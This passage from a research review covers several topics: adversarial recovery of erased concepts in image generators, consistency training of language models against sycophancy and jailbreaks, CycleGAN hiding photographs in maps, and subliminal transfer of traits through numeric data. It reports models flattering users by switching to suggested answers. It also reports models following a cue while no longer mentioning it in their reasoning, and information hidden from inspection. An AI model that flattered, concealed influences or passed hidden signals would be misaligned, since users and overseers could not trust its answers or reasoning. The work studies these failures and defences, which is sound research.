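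This protection may not extend to a different kind of search. The word-vector test still succeeded against AdvUnlearn in 66.31% of cases, although the two wording tests found almost nothing. Srivatsan and colleagues attribute such failures to "blind spots" that adversarial training doesn't reach.

AdvUnlearn lowered this search's success rate by 28 points for nudity but by less for other concepts. When Srivatsan and colleagues erased the tench, a kind of fish, the word-vector search recovered it from the original model in 97.2% of cases and from AdvUnlearn in 91.0%. For Van Gogh's style, the figures were 68.0% and 51.8%.

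The rows for earlier methods in *BARRIER* are identical to those in *STEREO*, so Miksa and colleagues evidently copied them, and their table is not an independent check. The absolute rates also depend heavily on the setup. Zhang and colleagues report 73.24% for ESD on the first test, compared with 43.15% here. Srivatsan and colleagues say they used 95 prompts. Four cases out of 95 is 4.21%, but no whole number of cases gives AdvUnlearn's 3.40%, so the rows in that column may not share the same prompts. The large differences still hold, but the difference between 3.40% and 4.21% is not meaningful.

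Two later papers support the second finding. *SuMa* (2025) reports that the word-vector search still defeated earlier robust methods such as RACE, while STEREO withstood it but reduced image quality. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a faster method that also trains on found inputs, and lists vulnerability to this search as one of the method's limitations.

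### A second erasure from the original model

Srivatsan and colleagues found that the repeated rounds in STEREO's first stage damage the model. By the last round, FID had risen to 50.32, and although the wording search no longer succeeded, the word-vector search still did in 54.73% of cases. They therefore keep the inputs found during these rounds and discard the damaged model. In the second stage, they erase the concept from the original model in a single round of fine-tuning.

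That fine-tuning has a different target. Besides the found inputs p₁ to p_K, it uses anchor prompts, which mention the concept in a setting that the model should preserve. Leaving out a rescaling step, the target is

ε₀(x_t | ∅) + (η − 1) · [d(a) − (1/K) · Σ d(p_i)],

where a is an anchor prompt. If a is "parachute in the sky" and the inputs to erase all stand for "parachute", the subtraction leaves roughly "sky". The model therefore learns what to draw instead of the parachute, whereas ESD only teaches it what to move away from. Srivatsan and colleagues use 200 anchor prompts, written by GPT-4, and average over the found inputs so that these don't overwhelm the anchor.

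The experiments roughly separate the two changes. "ESD's target" and "STEREO's target" are the fine-tuning targets, used with and without the found inputs.

| Training | Wording, without access | Word vectors | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD's target, concept name only | 35.79% | 86.31% | 14.49 |
| ESD's target, with found inputs | 0.00% | 35.78% | 38.06 |
| STEREO's target, concept name only | 4.21% | 46.31% | 11.58 |
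| STEREO's target, with two found inputs | 2.10% | 4.21% | 15.70 |

Found inputs lowered the success rate of the word-vector search by 51 points with ESD's target and by 42 with STEREO's. STEREO's target alone lowered it by about as much and kept the pictures usable. With that target, a single found input was enough to lower the rate from 46.31% to 8.42%. Against the wording search, most of the improvement came from the target, so STEREO's good result there is little evidence of what found inputs contribute. Found inputs also didn't help with every target, and the word-vector search succeeded in 86.31% of cases when the fine-tuning mapped each found input to a fixed substitute.

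STEREO's resistance to the third test is also less surprising given that its first stage searches among word vectors too. The third test is thus of the kind it trained on, although Srivatsan and colleagues kept the training and testing material separate. STEREO's low figures fit the pattern in AdvUnlearn's results, but they don't show that it would withstand a kind of search that nobody has tried on it. Even the familiar kind recovered Van Gogh's style in 17.0% of cases and the tench in 9.78%. Srivatsan and colleagues also note that the repeated searches take longer than methods that work by formula, and that erasing several concepts at once may be harder.

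### Protecting the rest of the model instead of searching

BARRIER trains the generator on 800 unsafe and 800 safe pictures that the original model made beforehand, instead of searching for prompts. The generator learns to respond to an unsafe prompt with the prediction for a safe one. The main idea is to limit where training changes a layer's response. Miksa and colleagues record the layer's activations (the numbers it works with) for the unsafe pictures and find the range that contains most of them along each main direction. Training can change the layer's response freely within those ranges, but is penalised for changing it in the neighbouring ones.

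The penalty adds the squares of the smallest and largest possible changes in a layer's output over a protected range of inputs. Suppose training raises a weight by 0.1 and the protected range runs from 2 to 4. The output then changes by between 0.2 and 0.4, and the penalty is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. Lowering the penalty limits the change for every input in the range, including values that never occurred in the data.

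The word-vector search succeeded against BARRIER in 13.68% of cases, far less often than against AdvUnlearn, so training on found inputs isn't the only way to make recovery harder. But BARRIER did much worse than AdvUnlearn on both wording tests and had the highest FID in the comparison. Miksa and colleagues call its result on the first test the lowest among methods without adversarial training. That is true only of the methods they list, since Srivatsan and colleagues' table includes another such method with a lower result, 25.80%.

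All these recovery rates come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and erasure can work differently on a newer generator. On Flux.1, ESD reduced detections only from 605 to 506, while BARRIER reduced them to 171. Miksa and colleagues report no recovery test results for Flux.1.

### Pictures as evidence about representations

The tests measure what the generator draws, which is only indirect evidence of what its representations hold. A failed search shows only that this search didn't find a way to the concept. AdvUnlearn, for example, leaves the weights of the picture network untouched, so that network should still be able to draw whatever it could before. The new text encoder only stops certain prompts from producing it. In the terms used for voice conversion, that is closer to ignoring the concept than to erasing it. A probe on the picture network's hidden states would test more directly whether the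 concept remains, but the comparison doesn't include one. BARRIER's mathematical guarantees cover only what the model preserves, and Miksa and colleagues say they don't assess whether the concept is still in the model.

A successful search is also hard to interpret. Gandikota and colleagues mention that people can teach a generator a new subject by attaching a new token to a handful of pictures. A word vector that brings back the tench might therefore combine the model's remaining representations of fish, scales and water, without using any surviving representation of the tench itself. Running the same search on a generator trained without pictures of the concept would show how often that happens.

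## Teaching language models to ignore prompt cues with their own answers

ESD trains an image generator towards a target computed by a frozen copy of the original model, and consistency training does something similar for language models. Here the unwanted information is a cue in the prompt that points to an answer without giving a valid reason for it, such as "I think the answer is B". Language models often switch to the suggested answer even when they would have been right without the cue, which is called sycophancy. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tests four kinds of cue on questions that each model answers correctly when no cue is present. Alignment-trained models followed all four kinds, at rates from 4% to 98%.

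If a model already answers a prompt well without a cue, developers can use that answer to train it to ignore the cue, instead of writing a good answer to every prompt that contains one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods. One trains the model to give the same answer with and without the cue, and the other trains it to have the same hidden states in both cases.

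In both, the developers write the cues in advance, so the model generates only the training targets. SelfVC does the reverse, with the model generating the altered inputs and a real recording serving as the target. A poor conversion in SelfVC therefore only gives the synthesiser a worse input, whereas a language model trained on its own wrong answer learns to give that answer.

### Matching the answers

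James Chua and colleagues introduced the first method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It works as follows.

1. Take a question without a cue, called the clean prompt, for example "What is 2 + 2? (A): 5, (B): 4".
2. Have the model answer it with its starting weights, and save the answer y.
3. Add a cue, such as a sentence in which the user says they like answer A.
4. Fine-tune the model to make y more probable after the cued prompt, by lowering −log p(y | cued prompt).

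The model produces all the answers before fine-tuning starts, so unlike SelfVC's conversions, they don't change as it learns.

### Matching the hidden states

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, ignores the answer and works on the prompt. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer updates a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). Write h_θ,t,l for the vector at token t after layer l, when the model has weights θ. The loss is

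L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(cued) − sg(h_θ₀,t,l(clean))‖²,

where θ₀ is the starting weights and sg is a stop-gradient, which makes training treat the clean vector as a constant. Suppose one number in the vector is 0.2 on the clean prompt and 0.8 on the cued one. If training could move both, they might meet at 0.5, which would change how the model reads ordinary questions. With the clean value held at 0.2, only the cued value moves.

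The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. If the cue comes before the question, these are the tokens of the question and whatever follows it. The cue's tokens have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues first tried training at every position, but this made the model's behaviour diverge. The restriction has a drawback when a cue comes at the end of the prompt, because the two prompts may then share only a few closing tokens.

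Latent adversarial training also works on hidden states, but it searches for harmful changes to them, while ACT uses the changes that actual cues cause.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching hidden states could work. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. In each prompt, the user suggested a wrong answer. As the model ran, they overwrote its hidden states with those from the clean prompt, which left out the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time when they overwrote every layer, 65% when they overwrote only layer 20, and 49% when they changed nothing.

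The 86% is probably close to the best possible result. Without a cue, the model gets 61% of these questions right. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick any particular one 13% of the time and avoid it 87% of the time. Overwriting all the layers therefore seems to remove almost all of the cue's effect. ACT itself reached only 64% on this model.

### Fresh answers and an older model's answers

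Irpan and colleagues compared both methods with fine-tuning on answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, gave to the same kind of question. In each cell, the first percentage is how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on MMLU without cues.

| Model | Before training | Older model's answers | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 |
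| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 |

The model's own answers were clearly better targets than the older answers. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, training on the older answers lowered accuracy by 24 points and increased sycophancy. BCT and ACT did about equally well overall, though ACT's gain on Gemini is within the margin of error. Neither method came close to removing the cue's effect. By the estimate used above for Gemma 2 2B, BCT closed only 30% to 45% of the gap between each model's starting score and the score it would have without the cue's influence.

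GPT-3.5-Turbo is both a different model and a weaker one, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Irpan and colleagues also applied the same methods to jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. Their experiment comes closer to separating the effects because the older answers came from the previous generation of the same model family. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks from one test set succeeded 67.8% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on the older answers and 2.9% after BCT. But the share of harmless, jailbreak-like requests that the model answered fell from 98.1% to 87.5% after training on the older answers and to 73.1% after BCT. On Gemma 3 4B, training on the older answers reduced the jailbreak success rate to 3.9%, and BCT reduced it only to 33.7%. So a model's own answers are not always the best ones to train on,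 and much of their advantage in the first experiment probably came from GPT-3.5-Turbo being weaker.

ACT did worse than BCT on jailbreaks, with a success rate of 52.2% on Gemini, but the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless requests.

### Whether the two methods learn the same thing

Irpan and colleagues tracked the losses of both BCT and ACT while training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with each method. The distance between the hidden states on clean and cued prompts, which ACT minimizes, rose during BCT, and BCT's loss hardly fell during ACT. They conclude that the two methods produce different solutions.

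BCT clearly teaches the model to ignore a cue, since the answers with and without the cue become more alike while the hidden states come to differ more. ACT is closer to erasing the cue. If its loss reached zero, the hidden states on the shared tokens would contain no trace of the cue. At any higher loss, some trace would remain, and a probe might detect a small but regular difference. The cue's own tokens also stay in the prompt, where the model can attend to them as it writes its answer.

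In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods on the same questions, then examined how cues still affected the models' answers. Earlier work had identified a small group of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that carry a cue to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that the cue still caused after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The cue therefore still influenced answers through these heads after all four methods, but less than before training.

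They also copied the attention weights of a few layers at a time from the trained model into the original. For ACT, most of the improvement came from layers before these heads. The same was true of BCT on Gemma, but on Llama about a quarter of BCT's improvement came from layers after the heads. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because two methods can change hidden states differently and still weaken the same route.

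### Correct cues lose their influence too

A user who says "I think the answer is B" is sometimes right. Gupta and colleagues took questions that the model got wrong without a cue and added a cue for either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the model followed each kind of cue on more than half of the questions. After training, it followed both kinds far less often, and their influence fell by about the same amount.

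The training targets help explain this. Of the 1,213 training questions, 239 had a cue that named the right answer. On 144 of these, Gemma's own answer to the clean prompt differed from the cue, so BCT trained it to give a wrong answer when the user was right. Gupta and colleagues tried correcting such targets with the true labels, but this mostly weakened BCT's overall effect and didn't teach the model to tell correct cues from incorrect ones. They report that reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does better when the cue is right half the time. That approach requires the true answers, which consistency training was meant to make unnecessary.

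The position of the cue also mattered. In training, the cue always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow the cue. BCT did little better on Gemma, and it made the tendency stronger on Llama.

Some of BCT's benefit may not come from the cues. As a control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same answers without the cue in the prompt. This gave two thirds of BCT's improvement on the trained type of cue for Gemma, but increased cue following for Llama. The study covers only two small models that answered with a single letter, and many of its comparisons were exploratory. However, Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so their tests could not have revealed that models also stop following good ones.

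A model can also learn to ignore much more than the developer intended. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes training a model not to take on Hitler's persona when a prompt contains facts about his life. After BCT, the model didn't take on any of the 44 personas tested, including harmless ones. A method that matches attention patterns instead of answers only partly suppressed the harmful personas, but the model still distinguished them from harmless ones.

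### Reinforcing the model's own faults

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. If it doesn't, the model learns to repeat its faults on cued prompts. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this, and for jailbreaks they kept only requests that the model had refused in their clean form.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the starting model is already faulty. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To make a model sycophantic, they trained it on arithmetic questions in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. They then tested whether it would also confirm wrong answers. The table gives the change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points, and, in brackets, the share of the 20 runs that improved.

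| Fault | After ACT | After BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 (100%) | −48.5 (95%) |
| Broadly harmful behaviour learned from narrow bad advice | −17.2 (95%) | −17.5 (95%) |
| Relying on a misleading word in restaurant reviews | +9.5 (30%) | −13.2 (70%) |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 (10%) | +10.0 (35%) |

Sycophancy, which these methods were designed to reduce, got worse with both BCT and ACT, though only the ACT result is statistically significant. Africa and Mani propose that sycophancy is a stable habit, so a model that agrees with itself more also flatters more, while exploiting a scoring flaw takes a different form each time and is easily disrupted.

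They also note that their models were systematically sycophantic beforehand, so even answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. This is a little puzzling, because their example of a clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and includes no opinion to agree with. A model fine-tuned only to confirm answers may still praise the user on such prompts.

Training a model on its own most likely answers, with no cues and no selection among candidates, changed sycophancy by only −0.7 points. Africa and Mani infer that scoring and selecting answers causes the increase. This may be true of the other five methods they tested, but it can't explain the results in the table, because neither ACT nor BCT selects among candidates.

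The finding applies mainly to models without instruction tuning. In a comparison of two Llama base models with their instruction-tuned versions, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base models and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones. Irpan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, so the two papers are compatible. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means before applying consistency training, and to test for it again afterwards.

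### A cue that the model follows but no longer mentions

A model that reasons in writing before it answers sometimes mentions the cue, which shows readers that the cue influenced the answer. BCT's targets never mention the cue, because the model wrote them without seeing it. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a cue still changed a model's answer after BCT, the written reasoning mentioned the cue much less often than before training. This happened in both models they tested, but not in a control that trained on the same kind of answers without cues. BCT had therefore hidden some of the cue's influence instead of removing it.

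Their alternative, rate matching, constrains only how often the model gives the suggested answer. The current model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. If p is the rate at which it gives the suggested answer with the cue, and p_ref the rate without, each cued response earns the reward

r = −(p − p_ref) · (T − p),

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the rates are 0.40 and 0.05. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes the second kind more common, whatever the reasoning says about the cue.

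On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching reduced cue following as much as BCT did for types of cue not used in training. On GPT OSS 20B, it reduced cue following on these types more than BCT, whose average effect was indistinguishable from zero. BCT reduced cue following more on the trained type. After rate matching, the models mostly mentioned the cue as often as before, though GPT OSS mentioned the trained type less often. Rate matching needed 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but used far more computation per question.

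Rate matching also keeps its target up to date, because the current model produces the uncued answers. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) presents another method that trains on the current model's responses, with supervision from the same model given the contrasting prompt. It reports that this method reduced the sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, while fine-tuning on targets made once in advance reduced it to 11.2%. The fixed targets also lowered the score on a mathematics test by 28 points in one case, which the newer method largely avoided. These results are some of the more direct evidence that self-generated material works better when it comes from the current model, although the two methods also differ in their training objective.

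### The case for self-consistency, and cues the model writes itself

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency in general. Their main reason is that some faults can't be seen in any single answer. A flattering reply may look reasonable until one compares it with the reply to a user who holds the opposite view. They propose giving each group of answers a score of 0 if the answers are related as they should be and −1 if they aren't. They also argue that checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing the right one, so a language model could do the checking at scale.

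Agreement alone is a weak goal, since a model that gave everyone the same evasive reply would score perfectly. Pres and colleagues recognise this and suggest combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far the model may drift from its starting point. Consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers is better. BCT and ACT assume that the answer given without the cue is better, but this assumption failed in Africa and Mani's experiments. Pres and colleagues cite that result but still consider consistency worth pursuing, with safeguards.

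In all the experiments described here, the cues came from outside the model being trained. Imran and colleagues moved furthest from fixed templates. For each question, a separate model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote an argument for a wrong answer, and this argument was the training cue.

Pres and colleagues propose having the model write its own prompts. Given a rule, the model would try to write a prompt that makes it break that rule, then answer the prompt. The developers would keep the prompts that led to violations and train the model to respond to them properly. Repeating this as the model changed would resemble SelfVC's loop, in which the inputs adapt to what the model has learned. They give no results for the idea. The method would also need a reliable way to judge whether an answer breaks the rule, because a model that judged its own answers could miss the same violations in every round.

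## Information hidden inside self-generated examples

A generated example can look or sound free of the unwanted attribute and still contain it. For instance, a converted recording might sound entirely like the new speaker while a faint pattern in it still identifies the old one. A network that learns to read this pattern can rebuild the old voice, so training on such recordings would not teach the network to ignore the voice. The best evidence that generators produce such patterns comes from programs that translate one kind of image into another.

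### A photograph stored inside a map

CycleGAN, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image without any matching pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph Gy. Two classifiers push the networks towards realistic maps and photographs. A further loss penalises any difference between an image and its copy after the return trip:

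‖GFx − x‖ + ‖FGy − y‖.

Without this loss, F could produce a realistic map of somewhere else. But a map leaves out the colours of roofs and the positions of trees, so many photographs should give the same map, and G could not determine which one to rebuild. G can recover the original photograph only if the map contains these missing details, which must be hidden for the map to look real.

A generated map can look almost exactly right and still contain details of the photograph. Suppose a map should show a roof as plain grey, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the roof's brightness in the photograph is a. F, which turns photographs into maps, can colour the roof 0.5 + 0.01(a − 0.5), which never differs from plain grey by more than 0.005. G, which turns maps back into photographs, can recover a exactly by subtracting 0.5, multiplying by 100 and adding 0.5 again.

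Chu and colleagues noticed the problem when a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back perfectly from a map that showed only solid grey there. Increasing the contrast of the map revealed fine variation in areas that had looked uniform. Three experiments then showed how the hidden signal behaves:

- They added random noise to the generated maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. The change was almost at its maximum once the noise reached 3 of the 256 brightness levels, which is too little to see. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had much less effect, so most of the information was in fine variation between nearby pixels. Saving the map as a JPEG also ruined the reconstruction.
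- They edited a tree onto a grass field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree.
- They searched for a map that would make G draw a photograph of their choice. Starting from virtually any map, a faint change was enough.

The maps from the last experiment are adversarial examples for G, and Chu and colleagues argue that CycleGAN's training teaches F to produce such examples. G also became easier to control with adversarial maps as training went on, because both networks learn to lower the same loss.

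### Noise before the return trip

If faint noise destroys the signal, training with noise should make hiding it less useful. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, changed the loss for the photograph's return trip to

‖G(Fx + z) − x‖₁,

where z is fresh random noise, usually with a standard deviation of 0.06. In the roof example, G multiplies that noise by 100, which gives an error of about 6 in a number between 0 and 1.

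Their second defence was an extra classifier that sees a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to tell which is which. The generators learn to defeat it. It's not obvious why this should discourage hiding information, since a perfect reconstruction from hidden details would also defeat the classifier.

To measure how much G relied on hidden details, Bashkirova and colleagues replaced every colour in a generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use, which removes small deviations such as 0.505 in place of 0.5. They then measured how much the reconstruction error rose. The table gives this increase for aerial photographs and for frames from a video game, which the system translated into maps that label each pixel as road, building and so on. Accuracy is how often the generated map has the right label, averaged over the labels.

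| Training | Extra error, game | Extra error, aerial | Accuracy, game | Accuracy, aerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| With the extra classifier | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% | 24.1% |

Both defences reduced the reliance on hidden details and slightly improved the maps, but some of the comparisons also involved a change to the weights on the return-trip loss. For the extra classifier, Bashkirova and colleagues cut these weights from 10 to between 1 and 2, which by itself lowers the reward for exact recovery. They made a smaller cut for the noise defence on game frames. Only the noise result on aerial photographs comes from unchanged weights, and there the extra error fell by 44%.

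Hidden signals also appeared when the system translated between two animated people performing the same actions, even though each picture has exactly one counterpart and no information has to be lost. Adding noise without changing the weights lowered the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2. A system can therefore learn to hide information even when a translation without hidden signals would satisfy the loss.

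Noise is probably less effective at preventing F from hiding the attributes this report is about. The dots on a roof are all different, so F has only a few pixels to store each one, but a speaker's identity or a person's gender is the same throughout the example, so a generator can repeat it everywhere. Suppose F marks one of two attribute values by raising or lowering every pixel of a 256 by 256 picture by 0.005. Averaging over all 65,536 pixels shrinks the noise from 0.06 to about 0.0002, making the mark more than 20 times as large as the noise. Rounding the colours would remove this mark, but not one encoded in the choice of permitted colour for each pixel.

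### When the loss rewards hiding

A return trip doesn't reward hiding unless the loss can change how the system generates the example. Suppose one network with weights θ both makes the altered example x′ and learns to recover x from it, with loss L. The gradient then has two parts:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂θ).

The first part, with x′ held constant, improves how the network reads x′. The second part changes how the network makes x′ so that x is easier to recover, which rewards hiding information about x in x′. This second part disappears if the training program treats x′ as fixed data.

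It also matters whether the generator is trained to lower or raise the loss. The viewmakers described earlier receive gradients through the examples they make, but they learn to raise the encoder's loss, which pushes them to destroy readable information. DualFair's generator has to recover a record after switching its gender and switching it back. If gradients pass through the first switch, training rewards the generator for hiding information about the original record in the switched one, as in CycleGAN.

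In back-translation, a model rewrites a review and learns to recover the original from the rewrite. This training normally doesn't reward the model for choosing words that reveal the original sentiment, because ordinary gradients can't pass back through the rewrite. The rewrite consists of discrete words, so a tiny change in the weights either leaves a word unchanged or replaces it with another.

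But the decoder can still use information that already leaks into the generated examples. If rewrites of positive reviews happened to keep more exclamation marks than rewrites of negative ones, the decoder could learn to infer the original sentiment from the punctuation. The leak can even grow when no gradients pass through the generation step, as in the toy model of voice conversion, where a tendency to copy fed back into the next inputs.

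SelfVC is harder to classify because Neekhara and colleagues don't say whether gradients pass through the conversion. They write the altered recording for step i + 1 as the output of the synthesiser after step i, which suggests that they treat it as fixed data. Freezing the content encoder would not stop gradients from reaching the synthesiser, because they can pass through a frozen network to its input, which here is a spectrogram of the kind the synthesiser produces.

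The results suggest that hidden information was not a serious problem, whichever way they implemented the method. No classifier checks that the altered recordings sound like the new speaker, so with gradients through the conversion, the model could lower the loss most simply by leaving the old voice in place. The finished synthesiser would then make little use of the speaker embedding. But the speaker verifier made fewer errors than with fixed rules, so the synthesiser must have learned to use the embedding more. A weaker trace of the old voice could still have survived. Adding noise to the converted spectrograms and checking whether the reconstruction error jumps, as Chu and colleagues did with maps, would help to detect it.

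### A preference passed on through numbers

In all these cases, the generated example is the network's input. But in consistency training, the model's own answers are the targets, so the model learns to reproduce whatever patterns they contain. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that such patterns can pass on a trait that seems unrelated to the data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

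1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves wolves, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

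For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% in the best of the settings with the model's standard system prompt. Removing every word about animals from the data evidently did not remove the trait. However, there was no effect for dolphins, and none in Llama 3.1.

A small example shows how training on numbers can pass on a liking for wolves. Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights, w₁ and w₂, which start at 0. Each model's output on number prompts is w₁ + w₂, and its liking for wolves is w₁. Training the teacher to like wolves raises its w₁ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student is then trained to match that output. Gradient descent raises both of the student's weights equally, to 0.5 each, so its liking for wolves rises to 0.5 although it has seen only numbers. In a student built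 differently, whose liking for wolves is w₁ − w₂, the same training would leave that liking at 0.

More generally, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. With a squared-error loss and step size η, the student's first step is ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompts are about.

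This calculation assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, and an instruction doesn't change them. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's hidden states, and that the student learns a similar vector.

### How much the shared starting point matters

The calculation suggests that a student with different starting weights should learn little, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that this is because the link between an animal and particular digits has no meaning, so only a model with nearly the same internal structure can trace the digits back to the animal.

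*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar limit for a skill. A teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers made a student built on the same model better at counting letters. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

More recent work shows that sharing a starting point helps but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models with known training histories, so they could change one part of the history at a time. Each student had a control that learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the gain in the Pythia students' probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal.

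| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer occurred more often than chance would explain in every row, but it was far stronger between copies of the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. In OLMo, a second model family, the median gain was 9.6 points between copies of the same model and 2.1 to 3.4 points between different models.

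Sharing a model no longer helped in a different kind of training, where the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of them a different model was a better teacher than the student's own. The teacher's probabilities cover animal names even when no animal appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely words, leaving out 43 animal words sharply reduced the transfer.

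Ordinary prose can also carry more hidden information than numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes transferring a positive view of New York City or Ronald Reagan from one model family to another through normal-looking text. The student may be learning from hints in the wording, which wouldn't require shared weights.

The kind of information in the numbers also seems to vary between models. In earlier experiments, shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers largely destroyed the effect, suggesting that the signal was in their order. Tang and colleagues kept only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers and drew every number at random from those frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

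A model's own output is the most concerning case, because a model that trains on its own output always shares its teacher's history. If teacher and student are identical and see the same prompts, the output can't add a new trait. The risk arises when the two differ, for example because the teacher was given an instruction that the student doesn't see or because a round of training came between them. If a developer removes a gender bias from a model and then continues training it on text that the earlier version wrote, the bias might return even if every sentence about men and women is deleted from that text. None of these studies tested exactly that, but Tang and colleagues found that numbers from a teacher built on an early Pythia checkpoint could pass the teacher's preference to later checkpoints, sometimes more strongly than to the early one.

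### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is mostly a by-product of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA.

The rank r is the number of columns in B, and α sets the size of the change. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

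The wolf preference depended on the rank. Answers mentioned a wolf 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Preferences for other animals peaked at different ranks. In these experiments, the effect vanished when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, which in training began "You are Qwen". Without a system prompt at test time, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. Applying the learned change only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying it everywhere else did not. Accidental transfer is therefore less likely when the prompts used in training and deployment differ. But a developer who uses one standard system prompt throughout would match them without intending to.

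The claim about LoRA now looks too strong. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model when they fine-tuned all the weights with the simplest form of gradient descent, so LoRA isn't necessary. But their model was much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, and the result doesn't show that the wolf preference would still appear with full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. The effect of rank is also hard to isolate, because the best learning rate changes with rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore describes tuning the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning. Otherwise, a weak effect at high rank might only reflect a poorly chosen learning rate.

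### Related traits

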